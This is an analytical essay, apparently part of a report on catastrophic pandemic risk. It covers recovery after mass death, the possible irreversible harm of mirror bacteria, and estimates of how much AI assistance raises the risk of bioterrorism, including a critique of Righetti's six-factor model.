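An infrastructure failure would cause a worse famine after a less lethal pandemic, because more survivors would have to share the reduced harvest. If yields fell by 48% and people still farmed all the land, each survivor could have about 4% more of these crops than before if half of humanity had died, but would have 42% less if only 10% had died. However, a less lethal pandemic is also less likely to cause an infrastructure failure. Diverting corn and soybeans from livestock to people would make up part of the shortfall.

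Food stores would determine how much time people had to adapt. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) considers the reverse disaster, in which industry is intact but there are no crops. It concentrates on the United States partly because that country stores far more food per person than most. A food-importing country with a few months' supply would have to restore its trade or its farming much sooner.

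### Europe after the Black Death

The Black Death is the best historical example of mass death without social collapse. In June 1349, while the plague was still spreading, England's government issued an ordinance holding wages at their earlier level. Parliament turned it into a statute in 1351, and courts enforced it. The Church replaced dead priests, kings went on collecting taxes and fighting wars, and new universities were founded in Kraków and Vienna in the 1360s. There were also atrocities, including massacres of Jews whose neighbours blamed them for the disease. In much of western Europe, surviving labourers eventually gained higher wages and more freedom.

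Governments, courts and property rights can evidently outlast the loss of a third or more of a population, which counts against tying collapse to a fixed death rate. But most medieval Europeans grew food, and did so near where they ate it. When a neighbour died, his fields, ox and plough remained, and the survivors knew how to use them. Fewer than 2% of American workers farm today, and the rest depend on machinery and deliveries they could not replace themselves.

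The plague also took years to cross the continent, so towns rarely suffered their worst months at the same time, whereas a modern pandemic could strike every country within one season. However, medieval governments did not understand the disease and could not broadcast instructions, trace infections or make a vaccine. The Black Death is strong evidence about whether institutions endure, but weak evidence about whether a modern city could maintain its supplies of electricity, water and food.

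### Epidemics and conquest in the Americas

In the Americas, disease arrived with people who wanted to take control. Smallpox struck Tenochtitlan, the capital of the Aztec Empire, in 1520 and killed the new emperor, Cuitláhuac. Spanish soldiers and many more Indigenous allies took the weakened city the following year. In the Andes, an epidemic probably killed the Inca ruler Huayna Capac in the 1520s. His sons fought a civil war over the succession, which was just ending when Francisco Pizarro arrived in 1532.

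Both empires fell, but no one can say how they would have fared against disease alone. The Tlaxcalans, who sided with the Spanish, suffered the same epidemics but kept some self-government for centuries. Many towns in central Mexico also kept their own councils and land records under colonial rule. Loss of independence explains at least part of what looks like a collapse caused by disease.

The main warning from the American cases is that an enemy can exploit an epidemic. A deliberate pandemic, unlike a natural one, might have such an enemy behind it, who could strike the power grid while its operators were ill or release a second disease. The cases also show how much the death of a few leaders matters when the succession is unsettled. They offer little evidence about supply chains, since neither empire depended on imported fuel or parts.

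### Regaining numbers

If survivors persist, the time they need to regain their numbers depends on the growth rate. At a constant annual rate g, a population of N reaches a target T after t years, where

t = ln(T/N) / ln(1 + g)

Going from 800,000 to 8 billion people is a 10,000-fold increase, or a little over 13 doublings. At 1% growth a year, each doubling takes about 70 years.

| Share killed | Survivors | Years to 8 billion at 2% | At 1% | At 0.1% |
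|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | 35 | 70 | 690 |
| 90% | 800 million | 116 | 231 | 2,300 |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | 465 | 925 | 9,200 |

The world's population grew fastest in the 1960s, at about 2% a year, helped by vaccines, fertiliser and clean water. Before 1700, it grew by less than 0.1% a year over the long run. The 0.1% column may therefore be closest for survivors who permanently lost modern medicine. However, the Amazonian societies described earlier show that small groups with plenty of land can grow much faster for a time.

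Populations rarely grow at a constant rate. Plague kept returning to England after 1349, and the population probably didn't regain its earlier size until the seventeenth century. If a population grows by 1% a year but loses 40% of its people every 50 years, it increases by 64% between disasters. Each disaster then leaves it slightly smaller than it was at the start of the cycle, so it would never recover while disasters continued at that rate.

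Population size is also a poor measure of civilization. Great Britain was already industrialising in 1800 with only about 10 million inhabitants, so survivors would not need 8 billion people to rebuild industry, though they would need industry to reach that population again. Luisa Rodriguez (2020), in an essay on whether the collapse of civilization would lead to extinction, cites estimates that the Earth could support at most about three billion subsistence farmers, or about 10 million hunter-gatherers at the simplest level of technology. A world of three billion subsistence farmers could last for thousands of years without hospitals, universities or electric light.

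Whether such a world would count as recovered depends on the baseline. Sundaram and Mani quote a Future of Life Institute definition based on whether survivors could rebuild to current standards of living. Sienicki and Sienicki ask whether people keep or regain enough capacity for a viable human future, which need not include today's institutions or technologies.

### The case that survivors would rebuild

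Rodriguez considered catastrophes that kill 50%, 90% and 99.99% of humanity. The 50% case, which involves no damage to infrastructure or climate, is closest to a pandemic. She doubts that civilization would collapse everywhere, because four billion people could probably keep essential systems running in at least some regions. Most experts she interviewed agreed, but a few did not. One told her that some researchers expect the economy to collapse if 40% of people died or stopped working, but she found no written source for the figure.

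If society did collapse, she expects about 99% of humanity to die, instead of the 50% killed by the disease alone. Stocks of food and other goods would support billions of people for only several months to a year, and she thinks violent competition and hunger would reduce the disease's four billion survivors to between 10 and 100 million. A severity rating could therefore depend as much on whether society collapses as on the disease's fatality rate.

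The remaining survivors would have what Rodriguez calls a grace period of a year to more than a decade, or so she thinks it could last, in which to learn to feed themselves. Many wouldn't need to learn, since one to two billion people today are subsistence farmers. She takes seriously the cases of European explorers, such as the Franklin expedition in the Arctic, who starved in places where local people lived well. To see whether books could have helped, she checked a popular survival manual for the knowledge the explorers had lacked and found almost all of it. That test is weak because, as the novices in the laboratory trial described earlier show, having instructions doesn't mean being able to carry them out.

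Two philosophers think survivors of a collapse would likely rebuild. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), points out that an unrecoverable collapse would have to be worldwide, and that survivors would start with advantages their ancestors lacked, including domesticated crops and refined metals in the ruins. William MacAskill also considers recovery likely in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Farming began independently in several parts of the world, which suggests that people would return to it even if they lost it completely.

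Rebuilding, like survival, would be more likely with many independent groups. If 100 groups each had an independent 5% chance of ever restarting industry, there would be a 99.4% chance that at least one would succeed, and the others could then learn from it. But if there were a 20% chance that a shared obstacle would stop every group, the overall chance of success could not exceed 80%, no matter how many groups there were. Farming arose independently many times, but the Industrial Revolution happened once and then spread, so we can't infer from it how likely a second one would be.

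Rodriguez's evidence is weaker than her conclusions might suggest. She spent 5 to 10 hours on whether people could survive without modern food, water and power, and only one or two on conflict. She describes her estimates of supplies as very rough. She also asked only whether extinction would follow within about a generation, and left permanent stagnation and lasting dystopia for later work. There is little other research on the subject. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* notes that no university has a department for it.

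### The case that they might not

Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse, compared civilization in a 2019 BBC article to a badly built ladder whose rungs fall away as people climb. A short fall does little harm, but after a long one there are no rungs left for climbing back up. The comparison rightly distinguishes modern societies from earlier ones, where most people could return to farming after a collapse. How well it applies to a pandemic depends on which earlier ways of living would no longer be available to survivors.

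A shortage of fuel is the most obvious obstacle that might prevent survivors from rebuilding industry. Britain industrialised with coal that miners could reach using simple tools, and people have since burned much of the easiest coal. But large surface deposits remain in several countries, and a pandemic would leave behind open mines, dams and scrap metal. Charcoal can replace some coal, and Brazil still uses it to make some of its iron. Mulhall and colleagues suggest running tractors and generators on gas made from wood. MacAskill considers coal depletion a serious concern and a reason to leave some coal in the ground. Scarce fuel would probably slow a second industrial revolution, but nobody has shown that it would prevent one.

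Loss of skills is a weak concern if a pandemic kills half of humanity, but a strong one at the most extreme death tolls. An occupation with 50,000 practitioners worldwide would still have 25,000 if half of humanity died at random. If 99.99% died, it would have five, probably on different continents. Books would preserve some of what the others knew, but files on unpowered servers might be unreadable within decades. Equipment would decay as well. Rodriguez notes that some nuclear reactors rely on backup generators for cooling and could melt down if nobody maintained them.

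A damaged climate would make farming harder. Climate tipping elements are parts of the climate system that can shift into self-sustaining change. *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* cites an assessment that six of 16 are likely to tip at 1.5 to 2°C of warming, with effects that include the loss of tropical coral reefs and the long-term collapse of the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets. Such changes would flood coasts over centuries and reduce fishing, but they wouldn't end agriculture everywhere. Rodriguez expects people to keep farming in some regions even after a nuclear winter. That cooling would last a decade at most, whereas survivors of a pandemic and their descendants would live with today's warming for many generations.

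Conflict could destroy what the disease left intact. Sociologists have found that people usually cooperate after disasters, but Rodriguez points out that the victims in those studies could expect outside help. She believes the violence would subside once there was enough for all the survivors, because fighting would then be more dangerous than sharing. There are historical reasons to doubt this, since groups also fight over status, revenge and belief, and well-fed states have started many wars.

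Someone might also release more pathogens, and repeated attacks could keep a population from growing, as the example of a 40% loss every 50 years shows. Such attacks are less plausible after a complete collapse, because the attacker would also have lost the electricity, equipment and supplies needed to make a biological agent. The danger of another attack is greatest while society is damaged but still working, and again once it has rebuilt its laboratories. A disease that survived in animals could return without an attacker.

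### Permanent loss after a recoverable pandemic

Even a pandemic from which society could recover might lead to a permanent loss by leaving the world more dangerous for a long time. Haydn Belfield's *Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk* (2023) is part of a small literature on how a collapse might become an existential catastrophe without killing everyone at the outset. As an invented example, suppose that the chance of an existential catastrophe is normally 0.01% a year, and that a pandemic raises it to 0.1% for the 200 years that recovery takes. The risk over those two centuries rises from 2% to 18%. The time recovery takes can therefore matter more than the likelihood that people would eventually rebuild.

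War is one source of the extra risk. The world has about 12,000 nuclear warheads, and a pandemic would leave them intact but kill some of the people who guard them and negotiate over them. Governments that suspected a deliberate release might retaliate, perhaps against the wrong country. Stauffer and colleagues list the erosion of trust and cooperation among the common traits of escalating hazards. A nuclear war in the tenth year of recovery would hit a population with fewer food reserves, doctors and trading partners than today's.

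Lasting despotism would be a different kind of loss. Sienicki and Sienicki count permanent disempowerment as an existential outcome, and stress that people could remain alive and even prosperous with no realistic way to regain control of their future. A pandemic could lead to despotism if frightened citizens accepted surveillance and rule by decree, and the rulers later refused to give up those powers. A government that held the only vaccine could also demand obedience from other countries.

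Permanence is the hardest part of this argument to establish. Past dictatorships have ended through revolts, succession crises, economic failure and defeat by rivals. A permanent regime would have to prevent all of these, and AI systems that replaced soldiers, police and informers might help. It would also need to control the whole world, or at least face no rival able to challenge it. A total collapse would make that less likely by scattering the survivors into small groups that no regime could reach. The danger of despotism may therefore be greater after a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity and leaves strong states in place than after one that kills nearly everyone.

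## Mirror bacteria and harm that cannot be reversed

Survivors of an ordinary pandemic can start to rebuild once the disease subsides, but mirror bacteria might never disappear, because they could live in soil, water and other species long after the first people died. Nobody has made mirror bacteria yet, so the chance that they cause a catastrophe this year is close to zero. Their rating depends almost entirely on the possibility that the harm would be permanent.

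### What a mirror bacterium would be

Many biological molecules have a property called chirality, which means they can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Both forms contain the same atoms joined in the same order, but neither can be turned to match the other. Life on Earth overwhelmingly uses left-handed amino acids in proteins and right-handed sugars in DNA. Biological molecules work by fitting together, so a mirror-image molecule often fails because it doesn't fit. People can taste left-handed glucose but can't metabolise it, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.

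Chemists already make mirror-image proteins and pieces of genetic material. The body breaks them down slowly, which makes them promising as drugs, and WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) does not treat them as a focus of concern. A mirror bacterium would be a living, reproducing cell made entirely of such molecules. With suitable nutrients, it should grow as well as the ordinary bacterium it mirrors, because its parts would fit one another. It could not evolve from existing life, since evolution works in small steps and can't reverse all of a cell's molecules at once. Mirror viruses seem less feasible, because a virus needs the machinery of the cell it infects, and a mirror virus could not use that of an ordinary cell.

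### The argument of 2024

Scientists warned about mirror organisms as early as 1992, but others saw them as a safe curiosity. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* recounts that *Regenesis*, a book by George Church and Ed Regis, proposed that mirror life could be a contained system that would not affect other life. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a project to build mirror cells.

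Church later helped write *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), which concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence showed that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. The 38 scientists published a 299-page technical report alongside the paper. Some had long hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves, and most had at first doubted that the risk was serious. Their argument depends on a series of claims, and the quality of the evidence varies from claim to claim.

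The argument that mirror bacteria could cause irreversible harm begins with the immune system, where it has some experimental support. Immune cells normally cut foreign proteins into fragments and display them to other cells. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted this cutting and did not reliably trigger antibodies. Nobody has tested a whole mirror bacterium, so the claim that one would evade many defences at once is an inference. The argument is also based on an analogy with people born with certain immune deficiencies, who often suffer severe bacterial infections. But those infections involve ordinary bacteria, whose molecules fit the human body.

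Adamala and colleagues then argue that weak immunity to mirror bacteria would be enough to allow a dangerous infection. Ordinary bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy immune system clears them. Mirror bacteria would presumably get in the same way, and if nothing cleared them, they could multiply until they damaged or killed the host. They might not need to adapt to a particular species, so the group expects an unusually broad range of hosts. The observation about ordinary bacteria is solid, but extending it to mirror bacteria is again an inference. The inference is weaker still for plants and invertebrates, whose immune systems are less well studied.

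Outside a host, mirror bacteria would have few natural enemies. Bacteriophages could not infect them, for the same reason that a mirror virus could not infect people. This is also an inference, but a strong one, because it follows from basic chemistry. Adamala and colleagues think mirror bacteria would probably also evade many of the microbes that eat bacteria. They are less sure about the antibiotics that competing microbes release, and say only that mirror bacteria "may" resist most of them.

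A mirror bacterium would also have to find food. Many common bacteria grow well in the laboratory on achiral nutrients, which have no handedness, so their mirror versions should too. Such nutrients occur in many natural environments and inside living hosts. It is uncertain whether a mirror bacterium could compete there, because it would be worse at using the chiral nutrients its rivals eat. Adamala and colleagues think the lack of predators might make up for this.

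Their argument that the bacteria would then spread relies on an analogy with invasive species, which can multiply quickly where nothing eats them. Infected animals could carry the bacteria between environments, and the bacteria would evolve as they spread. The group "cannot rule out" a worst case in which a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans, would suffer pervasive lethal infections, but it gives no probability for this outcome. They add that a bacterium with fewer hosts could still do irreversible harm. In The Debrief, Micah Hanks quotes the technical report's warning that losing a few keystone species, on which many others depend, could severely disrupt ecosystems.

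The last step in the argument is that nobody could remove the bacteria. New antibiotics, resistant crops or viruses designed to attack mirror bacteria might protect some people and places, but nobody could deploy them across every ecosystem before the bacteria diversified. According to the technical report, releasing such viruses might reduce the bacteria's peak numbers but would have little realistic chance of preventing large, irreversible harm. This is an inference from the scale of the problem, and it is hard to dispute. The amphibian skin fungus described earlier is a milder example of the same persistence.

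A chain is usually less likely than any of its links. If five links were independent and each had a 60% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about 8%. But these links all depend on how badly the mismatch between molecules disrupts ordinary biology. If it severely disrupts immune recognition, it probably disrupts predation too, so the chance that all five hold would be higher than 8%. These probabilities are also conditional on someone creating a robust mirror bacterium and letting it escape.

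### Objections

Some biologists doubt that mirror bacteria would thrive. Molecular biologist Andrew Ellington expects them to be at a gross competitive disadvantage, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. According to the Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025), experts at a British government roundtable in January 2025 said that the mismatch that hides a mirror bacterium from the immune system might also stop it from causing disease, for example by preventing it from entering a host's cells. They did not know which effect would be larger.

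Adamala and colleagues answer that a bacterium need not enter cells or produce a toxin to cause harm if it can keep growing. The roundtable accepted that mirror bacteria might act like a cancer, taking up oxygen, nutrients and space, and that even a little growth could be harmful. So the objection is strongest against the claim that mirror bacteria would outcompete other microbes in soil or seawater, and weaker against the claim that they could kill an infected person.

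Others think the immune system would cope better than the group expects. A commenter on *biological risk from the mirror world*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gave a less than 1% chance that a mirror bacterium would be meaningfully more dangerous to people than the original. The commenter argued that people can make antibodies to many unnatural substances and that ordinary bacteria already have some mirror amino acids in their cell walls. Both points are correct, but the ability to make an antibody doesn't help if nothing prompts the body to make it.

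A speaker at *Beyond the immune system countermeasures for mirror life*, a 2026 session of the American Association of Immunologists, described preliminary vaccine experiments in which mice produced antibodies to mirror protein fragments that researchers had attached to ordinary proteins. The speaker thought the fragments alone were unlikely to trigger strong immunity. Nobody has shown that the antibodies would protect against infection, and the panel did not know whether the receptors that first detect bacteria would recognise mirror molecules. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, considers immune detection the next big question to test, and says a laboratory with funding could do so without advancing the creation of mirror life.

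The evidence on antibiotics has become less encouraging. The British roundtable said some current antibiotics could eliminate escaped mirror bacteria. WHO expects only a few to work, because most depend on the handedness of their target. Researchers can test this without a mirror bacterium, because the mirror image of an antibiotic should act on ordinary bacteria exactly as the ordinary antibiotic would act on mirror bacteria. Researchers tested mirror forms of several antibiotics in a 2026 study described at the AAI session, and most were largely inactive. Computer simulations in *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets* also suggest that antibiotics would be less effective against mirror bacteria. A reviewer of another paper, *Evaluation of antibiotic and peptide vaccine strategies for mirror bacterial infections*, objected that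 parts of it rested on hypothetical scenarios and selective citation.

Even a very good antibiotic would change the severity more than the recoverability. It could keep treated people alive, but the bacteria would remain in the environment, and people would need treatment for as long as the bacteria persisted there. Most crops and wild animals would go untreated. Closing its borders can protect an island from infected travellers, but it would not keep out bacteria that birds or ocean currents might carry.

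### How far away the capability is, and whether AI brings it closer

Most estimates put mirror bacteria at least ten years away. Adamala and colleagues wrote in 2024 that creating them was likely at least a decade off and would require large investments and major technical advances. Tom Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, gives the technical report's range as 10 to 30 years, and *The story of mirror life* (2025) reports estimates of 10 to 50 years. In the latter, Nobel laureate Jack Szostak, one of the 38 authors, says that it is probably "quite some ways off" but that much depends on how many steps prove hard. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* puts the cost at about half a billion dollars.

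The British roundtable was more sceptical. It reported some consensus that mirror organisms were at least decades away, and called their creation extremely difficult "if even possible". Scientists do not yet understand how to turn a collection of biological molecules into a living cell of any kind. The participants still could not rule out a breakthrough that would shorten the timeline.

These estimates have hardly changed since 2024. In February 2026, WHO still estimated at least a decade, and in July *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a RAND report by Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), referred to the next few decades. WHO and others draw heavily on the 2024 analysis, so their agreement is less reassuring than agreement between independent estimates would be. BBC Science Focus reports that the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, through which the 2024 authors organise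 meetings, warned in late 2025 that research with other aims might make mirror bacteria possible sooner.

Little evidence supports the claim that AI is shortening the timeline to mirror bacteria. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, states that experts predict AI may overcome current obstacles to making mirror-image molecules and machinery. It cites no experiment for this, only a source that it also cites for the 2024 call for a moratorium. Adamala and colleagues' *Science* paper never mentions AI. A Straits Times summary, which the newspaper labels AI-generated, also lists AI among the causes of progress. The Economist has called for limits on AI systems that could help with mirror-life research, according to *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language article from KZ24.news.

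None of these sources measures how much time AI would save. If AI doubled the pace of all the necessary research, 10 to 30 years would become 5 to 15. But much of the work is in the laboratory, and the National Academies found that design tools had not made ordinary viruses easier to physically produce. AI is speeding up research in general, so it is reasonable to expect some acceleration, but an assessor has no basis for a particular number.

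### The response since 2024

Scientists have discussed the warning at the US National Academies and at meetings in Paris, Manchester and Singapore, the latest in September 2026. A statement signed at the 2025 Spirit of Asilomar conference on biotechnology opposed creating mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called for red lines and a dedicated global forum. In *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2026) applied their framework for risky experiments on infectious agents and concluded that the potential risks of mirror organisms currently far outweigh the benefits.

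Restrictions on research are mostly voluntary. Ireland reports that several US funders have said they won't pay for attempts to create mirror life, while the UK's main public research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on work with potential for misuse. Parker, Crawford and colleagues wrote in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (July 2026) that governments had not yet set out policy responses. A more recent article, РБК-Україна's *Дзеркальне життя*, reports that a US government document on high-risk research mentions mirror organisms, which may mean restrictions are coming.

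It is also unclear whether anyone is still trying to create mirror bacteria. The 2024 authors believe that no researchers are actively doing so, but Kalra and colleagues note that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a viable mirror cell. Scientists now argue mostly about which research to restrict. Nearly everyone wants to allow work on individual mirror molecules. Biosecurity specialists tend to want limits on certain components of a mirror cell as well, while people in medicine and biotechnology worry about losing useful drugs and materials.

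### Why the case strains ordinary ratings

Many ratings measure how likely an event is within the next year or few years. Suppose the chance of a mirror-bacteria catastrophe is zero for ten years and then 0.1% a year for the next forty. The chance over all fifty years is about 4%, but an annual rating would show zero throughout the first decade, when prevention would be easiest.

The earlier formula for population recovery also assumes that the population grows at a steady positive rate after the catastrophe, but a persistent hazard could make that rate negative. If a population would otherwise grow by 1% a year but infections from the environment killed an extra 1.5%, it would shrink by 0.5% a year and halve about every 140 years. Even if the first wave killed fewer people than the Black Death, humanity would not recover unless it found a way to live with the bacteria, so a single death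 toll cannot represent the harm.

Assessors also could not learn safely from small incidents. Kalra and colleagues argue that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds, and that there are few reliable early warning signs. In that case, a government that waited for proof of danger would get it too late to act. They therefore consider the possibility reason enough to plan now. Participants in the British roundtable also wanted to prevent replicating mirror organisms, but thought that preparation for encountering them should be proportionate to the long timescale and low current likelihood. These positions are compatible if governments put most of their effort into prevention and less into stockpiling treatments that might never work.

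Early prevention is easier to justify for mirror bacteria than for most technologies because it would mean giving up relatively little. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts them with nuclear weapons, which gave their owners a strategic advantage and already existed when experts raised the alarm. Mirror bacteria appear to offer few benefits. Their main use would be to produce mirror-image drugs, some of which chemists can't yet make at scale, and WHO thinks better chemical methods could meet that need. If so, giving up mirror bacteria would be sensible even for someone who thinks the 2024 argument is probably wrong.

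## Estimating the probability

No terrorist has ever caused an epidemic, so nobody can estimate the probability of one by counting past cases. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) cites a tally of nine deaths from biological terrorism between 1970 and 2019. State attacks have killed more people, as Japan's did in China during the Second World War, but they are weak evidence of what a small group could do today.

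The absence of an event is also weaker evidence of a low probability than it seems. If the true chance of a terrorist epidemic were 0.15% a year, fifty years without one would be 93% likely. If the chance were 1% a year, fifty years without one would still be 61% likely. Such a record therefore favours the lower figure by only about three to two. It would take about 350 years without an epidemic to favour it by twenty to one, and the technology would have changed many times in that period.

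Forecasters disagree on which events to count. Williams reports that in the 2022 forecasting tournament, some people counted only confirmed and successful uses of biological weapons. Others added attempts and suspected uses, or cases where someone would have used such a weapon if they could have got one. Most settled on actual events, which gave a rate of zero for most of the questions. A forecast of zero isn't useful, because it would mean the event could never happen.

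Assessors fall back on two methods. In a stage model, they break an attack into steps, estimate the probability of each and multiply. Readers can see every assumption and replace the ones they doubt. However, the errors multiply too. If six independent estimates could each be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the product could easily be wrong by a factor of fifteen. The steps may also be linked, as the claims about mirror bacteria are. If 10% of people can manage each of two steps, multiplying gives 1% for both, but the right answer is 5% if half of those who manage the first also manage the second.

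The other method is to ask many people for the overall probability, let them compare reasons and revise their answers, and combine the results, usually by taking the median. This can cover routes that no modeller thought to include, but it is often hard to tell what a given estimate is based on. In practice the methods overlap, since most inputs to a stage model also come from asking people.

### A six-factor model of lone attackers

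Righetti, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, built the most detailed public stage model of AI-enabled bioterrorism. It covers individuals and groups of up to five people who act without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. It counts only epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people within three years. Six factors produce the result:

expected deaths per year = people × ability × evasion × attempts × escalation × deaths

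"People" is the number of people with a given education and enough money. "Ability" is the share of them who could make a known virus in a laboratory, and "evasion" is the share of those who would also overcome the practical obstacles outside the laboratory, including the police. "Attempts" is the share who would try in a given year. "Escalation" is the chance that a release grows into an epidemic, and "deaths" is the number of people such an epidemic would kill.

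Righetti estimates the first four factors separately for three groups. In the table, an arrow shows how a figure changes in his main AI scenario. The last column is the product of the others.

| Group | People | Ability | Evasion | Attempts per million per year | Chance of a release per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biologists with PhDs | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 67% | 0.3 | 0.60% → 1.21% |
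| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 26% | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.16% → 3.43% |
| Everyone else with the means | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 26% | 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.05% → 1.04% |

The chances add up to about 0.8% a year without AI assistance and 5.7% with it. Righetti puts the chance of escalation at 20% in both cases, which gives a 0.16% and 1.14% chance of an epidemic each year. His published figures, 0.15% and 1.05%, differ slightly because they are medians from 100,000 simulations, each of which drew a random value for every factor from its plausible range. The 90% intervals are 0.02% to 1.4% without AI and 0.15% to about 13% with it.

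The overlap between the two intervals doesn't mean AI might make no difference, because much of the uncertainty concerns things that AI may barely affect, such as how many people want to cause an epidemic. If that number is higher than Righetti thinks, both results should be higher.

In the table, AI also changes which group poses most of the risk. Without AI, the PhDs account for about three-quarters of it, although they are by far the smallest group. With AI, the graduates account for 60%, because there are so many of them that even if only a modest share gain the ability, they pose more risk than all the PhDs.

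### What drives the sevenfold rise

Righetti's AI scenario starts from two hypothetical test results. A randomized trial finds that AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of graduates who can make a particular virus within three months, and a panel of judges rates AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory. The scenario also assumes that nobody has added safeguards. The laboratory trial described earlier, which used models from mid-2025, found nothing close to a 10-point increase in completed work.

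The trial result accounts for only part of the published rise. If AI raised the graduates' ability from 1% to 11% and changed nothing else, the annual chance of an epidemic would roughly triple, from 0.16% to about 0.47%. The rest of the rise comes from assuming that ability also doubles among PhDs and rises tenfold among everyone else, and that people in the two larger groups become twice as likely to try once they believe they could succeed. This last assumption is a reasonable guess that no laboratory trial can test, and without it the annual chance would be about 0.7% instead of 1.1%.

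Righetti found the same interaction when he varied the graduates' figures separately and then together. Expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year when he raised only their ability, to 10%, and below 33,000 when he raised only their rate of attempts, to one per million. Expected deaths exceeded 100,000 when he raised both.

The report's evasion figures are inconsistent. Its summary table labels them as the share of people who would be caught or stopped, but the calculation uses them as the share who get through. The figure for graduates also varies, from 26% in the detailed tables to 33% in the summary and 50% in the text. Using 50% for both larger groups would raise the baseline only to about 0.2% a year, but it would raise the AI scenario to nearly 2%.

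There is also little evidence for the rate of attempts. Righetti searched databases of past plots for people who might have chosen an epidemic weapon if they could, and arrived at about 0.01 attempts per million graduates per year. He also compared epidemic terrorism with attempts to assassinate US presidents, which suggested about 0.1. His central figure is 0.03. Public records may miss most of the relevant cases. Sources list about eight US incidents involving the poison ricin this century, roughly one every three years, but some specialists told him that more than ten people a year in the country probably intend to use it. Intelligence agencies could narrow the estimate of the attempt rate better than academics can.

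Experts disagree about ability too. One earlier report put a highly skilled person's chance of success at 55% to 75%, while the median answers in a survey implied about 11% for PhDs. Righetti's 20% is a compromise between these figures. He also noticed that the answers depend on how long people keep trying. Most would-be attackers would probably give up within months, and most of the graduates who succeed without AI would need a year or more. An AI system would therefore change the total much only if it made people competent quickly.

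### Means and medians

Righetti reports 2,000 expected deaths a year without AI and 14,000 with it. His table lists 2.5 million deaths for the epidemic. Multiplying that by the annual probabilities, 0.15% without AI and 1.05% with it, gives 3,750 and about 26,000 deaths a year, so the expected deaths he reports are not the product of his central figures.

The reason seems to be that the table mixes two kinds of average. The probabilities and final death tolls are medians from the simulations, but the 2.5 million is Righetti's "range mean" for epidemics that kill between 100,000 and 10 million people. As with the historical death tolls, a few enormous outcomes pull the mean far above the median. A log-normal distribution with 90% of its weight in that range has a mean of about 2.7 million but a median of only 1 million. Using that median, 0.15% of 1 million is 1,500, which is much closer to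 the published 2,000.

The distinction matters for a rating because "expected deaths" normally means an average over all possible outcomes, including rare disasters, which a median largely ignores. The 90% intervals for annual deaths run from 146 to 35,000 without AI and from 1,200 to 305,000 with it. If the results are roughly log-normal, intervals that wide imply means about four times the medians, or about 8,000 deaths a year without AI and nearly 60,000 with it.

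The chosen range also leaves out the worst cases. Righetti compared several published distributions of epidemic deaths and found that most gave averages of 1 to 4.5 million. Excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowered those averages to between 0.4 and 1.1 million. His own range has a 95th percentile of 10 million deaths, or about one person in 800 worldwide. The model therefore mainly covers epidemics comparable to Covid-19 or smaller, and provides almost no information about events that could threaten civilization.

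In a further scenario, AI or another technology also helps someone find a virus that experts judge likely to spread as Covid-19 did. The chance of an epidemic rises only slightly, to 1.3% a year, but the assumed death toll quadruples to 10 million, and expected deaths reach 52,000 a year (90% interval 4,000 to 985,000). Expected deaths rise mostly because the assumed death toll is higher, whereas in the main scenario they rise because attacks become more frequent.

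These estimates leave out states, larger groups and laboratory accidents. Righetti therefore suggests reading his results as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI systems with these abilities. That is reasonable given these omissions, but the estimate for lone attackers could itself be too high.

### The reviewers' lower figures

Six specialists and five superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts about world events, checked the model in spring 2025. They entered their own values for each factor and then gave an overall judgement, which could differ from the model's result. Their median estimate of the chance of an epidemic was 0.1% a year without AI and 0.6% with it (90% intervals 0.01% to 1% and 0.1% to 3.3%). Their estimate of expected deaths rose from 2,000 without AI to 8,000 with it, a fourfold increase compared with Righetti's sevenfold one.

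The agreement is only moderately reassuring. The reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's estimates and reasons, which probably drew their answers towards his. Individual reviewers sometimes gave 90% ranges that didn't overlap. The group's uncertainty also grew with each step. Its range spanned about a factor of 10 for the number of capable people, 100 for the chance of an epidemic, and 1,000 for deaths.

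### Forecasts of an epidemic in 2028

A larger group gave forecasts without seeing Righetti's estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the 2025 study, in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%. Participants then considered 13 hypothetical results of tests on language models, and the median rose to 1.5% for some of these.

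One such result was an AI system matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment. Most participants expected this to happen after 2030. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the researchers then measured how well virologists do on the test and found that existing models had already passed the threshold, including OpenAI's o3, which had done so by April 2025.

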